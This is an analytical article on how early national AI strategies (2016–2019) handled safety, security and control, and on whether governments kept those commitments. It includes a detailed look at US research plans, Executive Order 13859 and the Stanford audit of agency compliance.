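# How early national AI strategies treated safety, and what became of their commitments

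## What the early strategies were and what counts as a commitment

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets country-wide goals and measures for artificial intelligence (AI), whatever its official title. Governments began publishing these strategies in late 2016 and had published 27 by the end of 2019. Most were plans for research, talent and industry. Many also made promises on safety, such as to test systems, set up advisory councils, fund research into reliable AI or help create an international panel of experts. It is hard to judge whether governments kept those promises without knowing what kind of document each promise appeared in and what its words meant at the time.

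The count of 27 comes from Kung (2020), *Building an AI World*, a survey for CIFAR, the Canadian research charity that runs Canada's strategy. Kung counted only coordinated strategies that guide a government's whole policy on AI, and left out AI chapters in broader digital or innovation plans. By that definition, 27 countries and the European Union had a strategy by the end of January 2020 (Norway's appeared that month), and 18 more countries were working on one. Other sources classified some countries differently. Dutton (2018), *An Overview of National AI Strategies*, already included Italy, which Kung still listed as drafting in 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed Denmark, Japan and South Korea as having AI measures within wider plans, while Kung counted all three as having strategies.

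Ministries write most of these documents. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) found that the job most often falls to ministries of information technology, of economics or finance, or of education, science and innovation. These departments have a stake in growth and few of them regulate safety, which is relevant to any safety promises in their plans. France instead coordinates its AI policy from the prime minister's office, and Canada gave the whole task to CIFAR.

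### What legal force a strategy has

Early national AI strategies usually contained very little that counts as a commitment. The first American strategy, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), came from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy. According to its covering letter, the plan did not define research agendas for individual agencies, which would continue to follow their own missions and budgets. The council repeated the disclaimer in its 2019 update, the *National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan*. An agency could therefore neglect the chapter on safety without breaking any rule.

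An executive order is stronger, because a president uses it to direct federal agencies to act, though a later president can revoke it. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, classes the American order of February 2019 among the measures that carry the force of law.

China's plan of July 2017 is harder to classify. China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an entry in a database of Chinese law, lists it as "Government policy". But in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, addressed the plan to every provincial government and ministry and told them to implement it carefully. Officials below the State Council can hardly treat such a notice as advice. The European Union had less power over its members, and its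 Coordinated Plan could only encourage them to adopt national strategies by mid-2019.

### The main strategies, October 2016 to December 2019

| Date | Government | Document |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | United States | National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan |
| March 2017 | Canada | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy |
| March 2017 | Japan | AI Technology Strategy |
| July 2017 | China | New Generation AI Development Plan |
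| March 2018 | France | AI for Humanity |
| By June 2018 | India, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | First strategies, in varying forms |
| November 2018 | Germany | AI Made in Germany |
| December 2018 | European Union | Coordinated Plan on AI |
| February 2019 | United States | American AI Initiative (Executive Order 13859) |
| March 2019 | Denmark | National Strategy for AI |
| June 2019 | Finland | Leading the Way into the Age of AI |
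| June 2019 | United States | Update of the 2016 research plan |
| July 2019 | Estonia | National AI Strategy 2019–2021 |
| October 2019 | Netherlands, Qatar, Russia | One strategy each |
| November 2019 | Malta | The Ultimate AI Launchpad |
| December 2019 | Serbia | Strategy for the Development of AI, 2020–2025 |

The months for Japan and France come from ailab.world's online directory, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, and most of the months from November 2018 onwards come from Kung. Some dates depend on what counts as the beginning. For Finland's strategy, ailab.world lists both a launch in December 2017 and a release in June 2019, and Galindo and colleagues date Japan's to 2018. The American research plan is five months older than Canada's strategy, which CIFAR describes as the world's first. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), the first edition of the CIFAR survey, claimed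 only that Canada's was the first fully funded strategy, which fits the record better. By August 2019, twelve members of the G20 group of large economies had a strategy, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *G20 AI Strategies* (2019).

### What AI could do, and which risks officials saw

When governments wrote these plans, AI systems each did one kind of task. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a companion to the American research plan, noted that the best error rate on a well-known image-recognition test had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. A program had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Speech recognition worked for fluent English in a quiet room but not with background noise, a heavy accent or a child's voice, and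 machine translation had only recently become usable. Companies were testing self-driving cars. The council shared the view of most private-sector experts that a system with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away.

So officials worried mainly about narrow systems in places where they could do damage, such as a car that meets a situation no engineer foresaw, a racially biased risk score that judges use in bail decisions, or a weapon that selects its own targets. They also considered machines more intelligent than people, and concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The best way for a government to prepare, they argued, was to deal with the security, privacy and safety failures it could already see and to fund research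 on the longer-term ones. This argument depends heavily on the forecast that such machines were decades away, which would give a government time to build expertise by working on ordinary problems. If it had much less time, the right near-term policies might depend on whether the fears were justified.

### Safety, security, control and ethics

In its narrowest official use, safety means avoiding physical harm to people. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in its *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which it put to the G7 governments, defined the principle as taking care that AI systems do not endanger "the lives/bodies of users and third parties". The American planners of 2016 took a wider view. They gave four main reasons why a system may go wrong even without an attacker: its surroundings may be too complex for anyone to test every case, it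 may keep learning after release and pick up behaviour that nobody predicted, its written goal may not match what the programmer meant, and its users may respond to it in unexpected ways. Safety in this wider sense means preventing harm from an AI system that fails, behaves in unintended ways or escapes its operators' direction.

Security involves an adversary, and the word covers protecting AI systems from attack and people from hostile use of AI. The American planners gave the examples of an attacker who contaminates a system's training data and one who makes small changes to an object so that a recognition system misreads it. In several strategies, "security" also means national security, which is a separate matter and mostly one for the armed forces and intelligence services.

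Control is the ability of people to direct, correct or stop a system. The American council held that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. The research plan counts users' ability to take back control when they want it as a mark of a trustworthy system. Chinese officials wrote of "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, a phrase that doesn't specify whether the operator or the state has control.

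Ethics is the loosest of the four terms. In the American research plan, it covers fairness, transparency, accountability and the design of systems that follow laws and social norms. The Japanese ministry used it to mean respect for human dignity and autonomy in research. Ethics also overlaps with safety. Kung sorted the strategies into eight policy areas, which included ethics but not safety, and the European Union's expert group made "technical robustness and safety" one of seven requirements in its Ethics Guidelines. Searching the strategies only for chapters on safety will therefore miss much of what governments promised about it.

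The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security, much as German *Sicherheit* does, so translators have to choose between them. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders one of the State Council's goals for 2025 as "AI security assessment and control capabilities", while the Foundation for Law and International Affairs translated it as "safety assessment". DigiChina's translation also varies, using "safe, reliable, and controllable" in one passage and "secure and controllable" in another. The translator of the China Electronics Standardization Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) explained in a note that "security" was the default wherever the choice was debatable. Counts of the word "safety" in translated Chinese documents therefore partly reflect translators' choices.

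The disagreement is political as well as linguistic. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety and security are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. On that view, Chinese and Western officials would be promising different things even if the translation were perfect.

### From aspiration to legal duty

A commitment is a statement that a named actor will do something that outsiders can later check. Much of what governments wrote about safety falls short of this. Suppose a government is uneasy about diagnostic AI in hospitals. It could put its unease on paper in five ways (all the examples are invented):

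| Form | Invented example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | "AI in our hospitals should be safe and worthy of trust." | Nothing definite |
| Task for a named body | "The Standards Institute will develop tests for diagnostic AI." | Whether the institute has produced tests, though it is never late |
| Budget line | "The 2020 budget provides 12 million crowns for tests of diagnostic AI." | The budget act, and later the accounts |
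| Dated deliverable | "The Standards Institute will publish its first tests by 30 June 2021." | Whether the tests appeared, and when |
| Legal duty | "A hospital may use a diagnostic AI system only if the system has passed the institute's tests." | Inspections, penalties and court cases |

An aspiration names no actor and no act, so it is not a commitment. The table ranks its entries only by how hard they are for a government to abandon unnoticed, with the hardest at the bottom. It does not rank them by importance, since a task with no deadline may grow into a permanent office, while a deliverable with a firm date may be a ten-page leaflet.

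Actual strategies mix these forms. Germany assigned €500 million to AI in its 2019 federal budget and said it intended to reach €3 billion by 2025, though the larger figure was closer to an aspiration until parliament voted the money. China's State Council set a goal for 2025, but when it set this goal it did not name a responsible body or explain how to tell whether a "capability" had formed. Stanford HAI's researchers faced similar problems with American executive orders. They classify each requirement as time-boxed, open-ended or ongoing and record any deadline.

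### Five statuses and the evidence each needs

In 2020, when some strategies were already in their third or fourth year, Kung listed how far governments had followed through as an open question. Five statuses describe most outcomes: funded, institutionalized, replaced, dropped and unverifiable.

A commitment is funded if a budget act, a grant record or an agency's accounts show public money for it. A total for the whole strategy is not enough. Canada's C$125 million had to cover research centres, professorships and a programme on AI and society, and France's €1.5 billion over five years was spread even more widely. Of the sixteen strategies that Kung dated between November 2018 and January 2020, eight had no funding figure, and most of the sixteen offered no new money or only enough for a few measures. Researchers cannot easily get the missing figures from other sources. Galindo and her colleagues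 reported that no comprehensive method existed to track and compare public spending on AI research across countries and agencies.

A commitment is institutionalized when a standing body, a regular procedure or a law now implements it. The evidence is a founding document together with continued activity, such as staffing, annual reports or a second round of whatever the procedure produces. A single launch event is weak evidence. The firmest form is a body whose existence and powers are set by an act of parliament, so that a minister alone cannot abolish it.

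Governments often reorganise, and many commitments move to other bodies. A commitment counts as replaced when its purpose has passed to a different body or instrument. The evidence must be either an official handover or a successor whose mandate plainly includes the earlier purpose. A later agency working on a similar subject is not enough, because its founders may not have known about the original commitment.

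A commitment counts as dropped when the government openly abandons it, by repeal or closure, or leaves it without an owner, money or follow-up. Open abandonment is easy to document. Neglect is harder to show and requires positive evidence, such as the responsible unit closing with nobody taking over its work, or the money running out with no more in later budgets. A commitment is labelled "unverifiable" if public records show neither fulfilment nor failure, but only after a search of the places where a record should be.

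One commitment can hold several of these statuses, at once or in turn. A testing centre might be funded by a ministry for four years, institutionalized when parliament writes it into law in the fifth, and replaced when the ministry moves its work to a new agency in the eighth. A verdict on the centre therefore depends on the year in which it is assessed.

Agencies do much of their work without publishing it, especially where security is involved, so a missing public record does not prove that a commitment failed. An official claim of success is not proof either. Ninety days after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the White House counted 21 requirements as completed. Using public evidence, researchers at Stanford HAI could confirm full implementation or substantive progress for 19 of the 21.

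## What the strategies of 2016 to 2019 said about safety, security and control

Almost every early strategy mentioned safety or security, but few governments wrote anything about either that outsiders could later check. The evidence comes from five published comparisons of the strategies, which mostly focused on other topics. None treated safety as a separate category, although two counted how often the word occurs.

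### How researchers compared the strategies

Kung and Van Roy (2020) both set out to map AI policy in general, Van Roy in *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the European Commission. Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021) looked for human rights in the strategies. Their report, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, came from a joint project of Global Partners Digital and Stanford University that Canada's foreign ministry commissioned. Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote *Agile Alliances* to identify which allies the United States could best work with on AI. Shackelford, Asare and colleagues, in *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?*, searched for norms that governments might already share.

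| Study | Texts compared | Method | Where provisions on safety ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung | 28 strategies published by January 2020 | Score from 0 to 5 for how specific the measures are, in eight policy areas | Ethics; data and digital infrastructure |
| Van Roy | 28 EU countries (including the United Kingdom), 16 of them with a published strategy | Measures sorted into five policy areas, without scores | Regulation; "from the lab to the market" |
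| Bradley and colleagues | Strategies of over 30 states and two regions, adopted before March 2021 | Close reading, plus interviews with seven experts | Ethics; regulation; infrastructure and cybersecurity |
| Imbrie and colleagues | Strategies of American allies and partners | Uses of chosen words per 100 words | A count of the word "safety" |
| Shackelford and colleagues | Over 40 strategies, 27 of them counted by software | Keyword lists for seven themes, plus close reading | Security; public benefit |

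The samples only partly overlap. Shackelford and colleagues used white papers from Austria and Italy that Kung set aside as drafts. For New Zealand they used a report by the country's AI Forum, whereas Kung found only that a minister was exploring an action plan. Van Roy took information from national contact points and let governments comment on the results, so that review is a better guide to what governments wanted to be known for than to what they left out.

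The classification of testing shows how much the choice of categories matters. Kung counted test environments as digital infrastructure, along with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Van Roy placed the testing of new AI pilots among measures to bring research to market. Both choices probably reflect the governments' own motives. A ministry could open a test site mainly to help companies launch products sooner, with any findings about safety as a by-product.

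Kung scored strategies on how specific their plans were in each policy area. A strategy got 1 if it only recognised the area's importance, 2 or 3 if it set broad goals or planned to develop measures later, and 4 or 5 if it set out specific measures, perhaps with funding. Data and digital infrastructure, talent and industrial policy had the most specific measures, social inclusion and the use of AI in government had the fewest, and ethics was in between. But a government could score well on ethics by setting up a council or paying for research on explainable AI, so a high score is no evidence that it had planned anything on reliability or testing.

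Bradley and colleagues read the strategies and found a similar imbalance. Almost all the strategies called for some protection against potential harms but mostly lacked details of how to provide it, whereas their passages on research investment and talent were often quite specific. Most mentioned human rights, but mostly in passing. Fifteen countries' strategies or accompanying ethics documents dealt with privacy, and those of thirteen countries and the EU dealt with equality or discrimination. Only four countries (Australia, Denmark, Malta and the Netherlands) addressed the right to an effective remedy, which is the closest of these rights to safety because it concerns what a person can do after a system has caused harm. The imbalance between growth and protection is probably the most reliable finding in the five studies, since Kung reached much the same result about growth by a different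 method.

The word counts are less reliable. Shackelford and colleagues found security in almost every text, but public benefit and accountability took up far more of the word count. Their keywords for security included "safety", "reliability" and "robustness", but "safety" was also a keyword for public benefit, and "security" sometimes came from phrases such as "social security" and "job security". Japan ranked among the top three countries for human-centred design largely because its officials wrote so much about "human resources". The researchers acknowledge the problems with "security" and "human resources", and describe keyword counts as only a rough proxy for a strategy's focus.

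CSET's figures have a different weakness because they seem to depend heavily on the length of each text. Imbrie and colleagues reported that "safety" made up 1.72 of every 100 words in Ireland's text, compared with 0.28 in Canada's, 0.17 in Australia's, 0.11 in Singapore's, 0.08 in the United Kingdom's and 0.06 in Japan's. Every rate given for Canada is a multiple of 0.14, which would fit a text of about 700 words that uses "safety" twice. Ireland had not yet finished a strategy, and its rates fit a text of about 640 words with eleven uses. One of the words counted in the British text has a rate of only 0.013, so that text must have been at least ten times as long as the Canadian one. At that length, a rate of 0.08 means at least six uses of "safety", which would be at least three times the Canadian count, even though the British rate is far lower.

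The counts can also miss a subject altogether. India scored zero for "privacy" in the CSET study, although Bradley and colleagues found very specific privacy commitments in its strategy. Imbrie and colleagues call their own measure crude and warn that India and the United Kingdom, which also scored zero, probably care a good deal about privacy. The CSET figures therefore can't be used to rank countries by their interest in safety.

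### What kinds of safety provision there were

Most of the strategies' provisions on safety, security and control fall into six categories: technical robustness, the cybersecurity of AI systems, certification and product safety, human oversight, military use, and loss of control or long-term risk.

Provisions on technical robustness concern whether a system works reliably and whether anyone verifies this. The one in Lithuania's strategy of April 2019 is typical. According to Shackelford and colleagues, it states that AI applications "should be ethical, safe, reliable and transparent". The provision does not make anyone responsible for checking whether they are. The American research plan and China's goal for 2025 were more specific, but most governments seem to have written provisions closer to Lithuania's.

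The strategies agreed more on cybersecurity. Sweden's government wrote in 2018 that safety and security "cannot be an afterthought" and belong in the early design of a system, and Shackelford and colleagues found the same idea in the American, French and German texts. This is a sound engineering principle, but a government can endorse it without doing anything. The same researchers found little discussion of the basic aims of cybersecurity, which are to keep data confidential, intact and available. Many passages on "security" were about using AI for national defence, policing or border control.

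In its 2019 strategy, Malta's government announced a national programme to certify AI systems, which it presented as the world's first, and gave the job to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. Denmark's more modest strategy of March 2019 included a label for companies and products that meet standards of data ethics, and a working group to apply existing law to AI and look for gaps that might need new legislation. An outsider could check a few years later whether the label and the working group existed. The label covers how a company handles data, however, so an unsafe product could still earn it. Russia's government planned to have a flexible system of AI regulation in place by 2030. That deadline was more than ten years away when the strategy appeared, and as of December 2026 it has not yet passed.

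Self-driving cars were the usual example in discussions of product safety, because an accident raises the question of who is liable. New Zealand's AI Forum discussed whether the blame for a crash while a car is driving itself would fall on the owner, the company that wrote the software or the manufacturer. Denmark's government promised to make legal responsibility for AI clearer. Most of these texts deal more with what happens after an accident than with what a manufacturer must prove before selling the car.

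Some of the firmest language concerned human oversight. Austria's advisory council on robotics wrote in its white paper that machines "cannot and should not assume moral responsibility", which must remain with people. Denmark's ethical principles put people's autonomy first and required that a human being can be held responsible for mistakes. Shackelford and colleagues found that most documents that took up the subject reached the same conclusion. But a principle that makes an operator fully responsible for a system does not give him control over it, and he may have no practical means of stopping it.

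Military use of AI was mostly absent from the strategies or outside the scope of the research on them. Shackelford and colleagues left defence out of their analysis, but noted that the Russian and French strategies mention it. Some officials were nevertheless concerned about it. In October and November 2019, Imbrie and colleagues sent a survey to 60 officials in 27 countries and the EU, and received 15 replies. Seven respondents named concerns about international security, a category that included lethal autonomous weapons, and a majority saw a need for international coordination on military uses of AI. Some governments may have planned for military AI elsewhere. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *AI for All, Security for Whom?* says Canada's latest national strategy still doesn't mention military AI, but that planning for it may be happening in classified channels.

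None of the five studies has a category for loss of control. The closest provisions in the strategies concern long-term effects. Singapore's government promised to study the "systemic risks and long-term impact of AI". In the Netherlands, the justice ministry's research centre had commissioned Utrecht University to look five to ten years ahead at the benefits and dangers of algorithms that make decisions, and at how well existing law would cope with them. The university would study five cases, including self-driving cars, judges and the moderation of online platforms.

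Finland's first AI strategy, from 2017, mentioned bleak predictions that AI would leave people with less work and less secure incomes, but called this unlikely in the next sentence. Bradley and colleagues found no evidence offered for that judgement. Later Finnish reports dealt much more openly with work, trust and security. Even so, the long-term risk raised in 2017 was to jobs, which most governments found easier to discuss than an AI system that nobody could stop.

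### Which provisions had money, an owner or a date

Most of the provisions that someone was responsible for carrying out were for study and advice, though Malta's certification programme was an exception. Besides the project at Utrecht, the Dutch government had Tilburg University research the privacy risks of facial recognition, with results due by the end of 2019, and asked its scientific council to investigate the effect of AI on public values. Denmark's government promised a data ethics council in addition to its working group and label. All of these are commitments, while the Lithuanian, Swedish and Austrian statements are aspirations. Russia's plan for regulation is somewhere in between because it has a date, but "flexible" could describe almost any regulation.

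Hardly any of the money can be traced to safety. Kung lists DKK 60 million for Denmark's strategy for 2019 to 2027, at least €10 million for Estonia's, €266 million for Finland's, €380 million for the Netherlands' and €90 million for Serbia's. Malta's government specified €6 million for a few individual measures, and Kung found no funding figure for Lithuania, Russia or Qatar. The figures cover whole strategies or large parts of them and don't separate out safety spending. Among the individual items, Denmark's government planned a DKK 20 million investment pool for companies with AI-based business models, and Estonia's set aside over €800,000 for research on putting AI-based decision support into state institutions. The Estonian research might have included work on reliability, but its stated purpose was to get the technology into use.

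The strategies usually lacked plans for testing. Governments assigned responsibility for councils and studies, and sometimes set deadlines, but their provisions on robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight rarely specified who would test a system or what would happen if it failed. A promise of reliable AI is harder to keep than a promise to commission a study, because it requires a standard, a laboratory and the power to act on test results. Few of the strategies provided for all three.

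It is harder to say which strategies omitted safety, because no researcher coded for its omission. The most likely candidates are those of the Gulf states. Bradley and colleagues found that the strategies of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia (whose strategy came later than the others) concentrated on data governance and attracting business. The Emirates were the first country to appoint a minister for AI, but Shackelford and colleagues left them out of their study because they found only a website, not a strategy document. The lack of a published text to hold the Emirati government to does not show that it ignored safety.

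A missing word is even weaker evidence. Italy's text scored zero for "security" in the CSET coding. But Italy's 2018 white paper, which may not be the document that CSET coded, proposed that AI should mainly improve human judgement and not override it. A search for "security" would miss this provision on human oversight. Russia's strategy is a clearer case of a gap on a single topic. Shackelford and colleagues found no mention of privacy rights in it, although the protection of human rights is one of its obligatory principles.

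### Why safety had such a small place

Several explanations have been proposed, and some of them don't match the texts. One is competition between states. Bradley and colleagues suggest that a government whose main aim is to compete may play down human rights, since taking them seriously could lead to restrictions on AI. Imbrie and colleagues see a trade-off between safety and speed, in which countries rush untested systems into use to gain an advantage. Both arguments fit the great detail in which governments wrote about talent and industry.

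Competition doesn't reliably predict which governments left safety out, though. The United States and China had the strongest reasons to fear falling behind each other, and both wrote more definite provisions on safety than most smaller countries did. Competition can also encourage governments to promote safeguards. Denmark's government wanted to become a leader in data ethics and spread its approach abroad, and Norway's wanted to lead in developing AI that respects individual rights. A small country with no hope of building the most powerful systems may do better to compete for a reputation for trustworthy ones.

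Another explanation is that governments treated safety as part of ethics, which is plainly true of the headings. Harvard researchers cited by Bradley and colleagues found eight common themes in statements of AI principles, including "safety and security" and "human control of technology", so people who wrote principles did treat safety as a subject. Strategy writers often left such matters to a separate text, as in Malta and Australia, and several Asian governments put the drafting of ethical guidelines outside the strategy. Lithuania's strategy refers to the EU's ethics guidelines as the foundation for EU members.

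That is only part of the explanation, because the missing detail mostly isn't in the ethics chapters either. The most common ethics measures in Kung's survey were guidelines and research on explainability and accountability. These help people understand a decision or find out who made it, but a system whose decisions are well explained can still fail in a situation that nobody tested. Treating safety as part of ethics made it harder to find and probably also changed it, since fairness and privacy took up most of the space.

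The weakness of AI systems at the time explains the gap on loss of control well, since officials who thought that machines with general human abilities were decades away had little reason to plan for it. It does not explain the other gaps, because cars, medical software and systems for public administration could already hurt people, and the strategies promoted their use. Some of the experts whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed complained that governments wrote only about the future of AI and never assessed its existing effects. So officials were willing to plan for technology that did not yet exist when they expected benefits from it.

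Some governments may not have known what to promise. Bradley and colleagues raise this possibility for human rights, and it fits safety at least as well. Finland's officials admitted that "it has yet to be specified what these principles mean in practice". The American planners said that many systems lacked the safety and robustness they wanted because of unsolved technical problems. A government in that position can honestly promise research, but it has little basis for certifying that a system is reliable. This uncertainty explains the vague wording on robustness better than competition does, though it doesn't excuse the failure to state who was responsible for the research or when it was due.

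The last explanation is the influence of industry and of the ministries that wrote the strategies. All fifteen officials in Imbrie and colleagues' survey said industry had a significant role in shaping their government's priorities for AI research, and some said it took the lead. The CSET researchers recommend public funding for AI safety research, partly because private companies are less likely to emphasise it. Industry's influence would tilt a strategy towards growth, as would the economics and technology ministries that usually wrote it. However, fifteen replies to sixty invitations are thin evidence, and Denmark shows that economic ministries can write a careful text if their government wants one. Its finance and business ministries produced a strategy that Bradley and colleagues singled out as unusually specific about human rights.

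Earlier documents from other governments may have mattered as much. When Kung grouped the strategies by score, many of the older ones, such as those of Canada, Japan and Taiwan, fell into a cluster focused on research and development. The newer ones covered most or all of the eight policy areas, including ethics. Kung suggests that the EU's Coordinated Plan may have prompted the change in Europe by giving member states a framework to follow. A government using this framework would write something about ethics, and could leave technical robustness to the EU's expert group, whose guidelines already listed it.

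## United States, 2016 to 2026: research plans, an executive order and agency compliance

American agencies could ignore the safety chapters of the 2016 and 2019 research plans, but President Trump's executive order of February 2019 required them to complete specific tasks, some with deadlines. A team at Stanford University later checked line by line whether that order, a second order and an act of Congress had been carried out.

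### Safety in the research plans

The National Science and Technology Council made safety and security the fourth of seven strategies in its 2016 plan. It wrote, "Before AI systems are in widespread use, assurance is needed" that they will operate safely and securely, in a controlled and well-understood way. It did not make anyone responsible for providing this assurance or give anyone the power to hold back a system that lacked it. The strategy took up about three pages, half as many as the one on long-term investment in AI research. The plan ended with two recommendations, for a framework to coordinate research spending and a study of the research workforce, neither of which was specific to safety.

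The council had a good argument for public funding. It assumed that companies would underinvest in some important research because the benefits would go to everyone, and it wanted the federal government to fund that research. Safety research fits that description, since a company that pays for a better way to test AI systems gets only part of the benefit.

The strategy also briefly covered long-term safety and "value alignment", which means making a system's goals match those of the people it serves. It said that AI systems might eventually improve themselves by rewriting their own software. It called for research on systems that monitor whether they still follow their designers' goals, ways to confine a system during evaluation, methods for inferring what users value, and values that would survive self-modification. These proposals addressed the problem of losing control of an AI system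 much more directly than the Singaporean and Dutch promises to study long-term effects.

The Trump administration's 2019 update left the passage on long-term safety in place. It also kept all seven strategies, according to *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC. The update added one strategy, on partnerships with universities, companies and allies. The Biden administration published a third edition in May 2023, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). It again made safety a priority and listed an existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term risks that remained. The plans committed no money to this research goal, which made it easy for three administrations to endorse much the same one.

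In July 2025 the second Trump administration published an AI Action Plan, which covers far more than research. It recommended a programme on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its output), control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the armed forces. The 2016 research plan had raised much the same concerns without naming a lead agency, and neither plan specified how much to spend on them.

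The amount of money that went to safety research is difficult to determine. The council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, but that figure covers every topic. In 2018, DARPA announced that it would invest more than $2 billion in new and existing AI programmes, whose aims included reliability and resistance to attack as well as cheaper and more capable systems. In 2023, the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million specifically for work on safe learning systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy, a private funder. That is about 1 percent of the 2015 figure. The 2016 goal therefore counts as funded, although the money for safety alone came late and was small.

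### What Executive Order 13859 required

Trump's order set six objectives: to invest in AI research, open up government data and computing power, reduce barriers to the use of AI, shape technical standards, train workers and protect the American advantage in AI. The order had no separate objective for safety and addressed it mainly in the objective on standards, which were to "minimize vulnerability to attacks from malicious actors", and in the statement that the public had to trust AI.

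Three of the order's tasks matter most here, and all three count as commitments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had to write a plan for federal work on standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, had to give them guidance on how to approach regulating AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had to publish plans for following that guidance.

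The funding clause was much weaker. It required agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority and budget an "appropriate" amount for it, but specified no sum. The clause did at least lead the government to report its AI research budget each year in a supplement to the president's budget.

OMB issued its guidance on 17 November 2020, about 16 months late. It urged agencies to avoid action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", and listed ten principles for them to apply, with public trust first and "safety and security" ninth. It also suggested alternatives to regulation, such as voluntary standards, guidance for particular sectors, and pilot programmes in which an agency waives some of its rules. An agency could therefore follow the guidance and decide to do nothing new about safety.

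The delay also mattered because Trump had lost the presidential election by 17 November, and the agencies' plans were not due until May 2021. The agencies therefore had to write them under a new president, who had not issued the order and had his own priorities. If OMB had met its deadline in the summer of 2019, the agencies could have finished well before the election.

### From the standards clause to the NIST framework

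NIST published its standards plan in August 2019, six months after the order. The plan described how to take part in writing standards but did not set any itself. Of the three tasks, this one went most smoothly, perhaps because NIST had written such documents for decades and did not have to wait for another agency.

Congress then passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility for risk ("govern"), works out where and how its system could do harm ("map"), tests and tracks those risks ("measure"), and decides what to do about them ("manage"). NIST lists safety, security and resilience among the properties of a trustworthy system.

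The order's standards clause called only for a plan, which NIST delivered. The clause's wider purpose, reliable and trustworthy AI, passed to a framework that rests on an act of Congress and has a permanent agency to maintain it. The order alone would not have produced that framework, but this commitment has lasted longer than most of the others in the order. NIST also became the home of the American AI safety institute.

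The framework's weakness is that it is voluntary. A company that skips the "measure" function breaks no rule, and one that adopts the framework decides for itself how much risk to accept. The Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not for abolishing it or making it binding. The 2019 standards clause thus led to a method for managing risk, but not to the assurance before widespread use that the 2016 plan had called for.

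### The Stanford audit

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), whose results first appeared in December 2022, provides the most detailed evidence on what agencies did. It examines three texts that have the force of law: Executive Order 13859, the AI in Government Act of 2020, and Executive Order 13960 of December 2020. In Executive Order 13960, Trump set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI, including that it be "safe, secure, and resilient".

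The researchers split each text into separate instructions, such as that an agency "shall publish" or "shall consider" something. In October and November 2022 they searched public records for evidence that the responsible agency had carried out each one. They looked for required publications at the prescribed web address, through a general web search, on the agency's own site and in the government's AI library. Where an instruction was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

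They found 45 requirements, but they report the main result in ways that do not match. In the abstract, fewer than 40 percent of the requirements could be verified as implemented. In the body of the study, 11 of 45 were implemented, "or roughly 27 percent", seven were not, and 26 could not be confirmed either way. Those three numbers add up to 44, and 11 of 45 is 24 percent. The study also has a table of percentages for each of the three texts, and only one set of whole numbers that adds up to 45 fits them:

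| Text | Requirements | Implemented | Not confirmed either way | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The correct figure is therefore 12 of 45, or 27 percent, and the 11 is a slip. The original table also swaps the headings "Implemented" and "Not Implemented". As printed, it shows that agencies had carried out 67 percent of the AI in Government Act, but the researchers write that agencies had met none of the four requirements in the act that had deadlines. "Fewer than 40 percent" is true of 27 percent but oddly imprecise. The phrase may come from the row for Executive Order 13859, where the share was 39 percent.

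Agencies complied least with the act of Congress, according to the corrected figures, even though it was the hardest of the three texts to repeal. OMB missed its October 2021 deadline for guidance on buying AI systems and reducing bias in them, and did not issue guidance on agencies' use of AI until March 2024. The government's personnel office failed to create a job category for AI specialists or to estimate how many each agency needed. Without that estimate, agencies probably could not have planned to hire people able to test an AI system.

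Even when agencies met requirements, they often did so late. The regulatory guidance and a report on giving AI researchers access to cloud computing each came about 16 months after their deadlines. A request for public comments on access to government data was only about two months late.

### The missing agency plans and inventories

Lawrence and colleagues separately examined the plans that Executive Order 13859 required regulators to publish. Neither the order nor OMB's guidance listed the agencies concerned. The researchers asked for a list but did not receive one, so they compiled their own, which had 41 agencies. By November 2022, 18 months after the deadline, 36 of the 41 had not published a plan.

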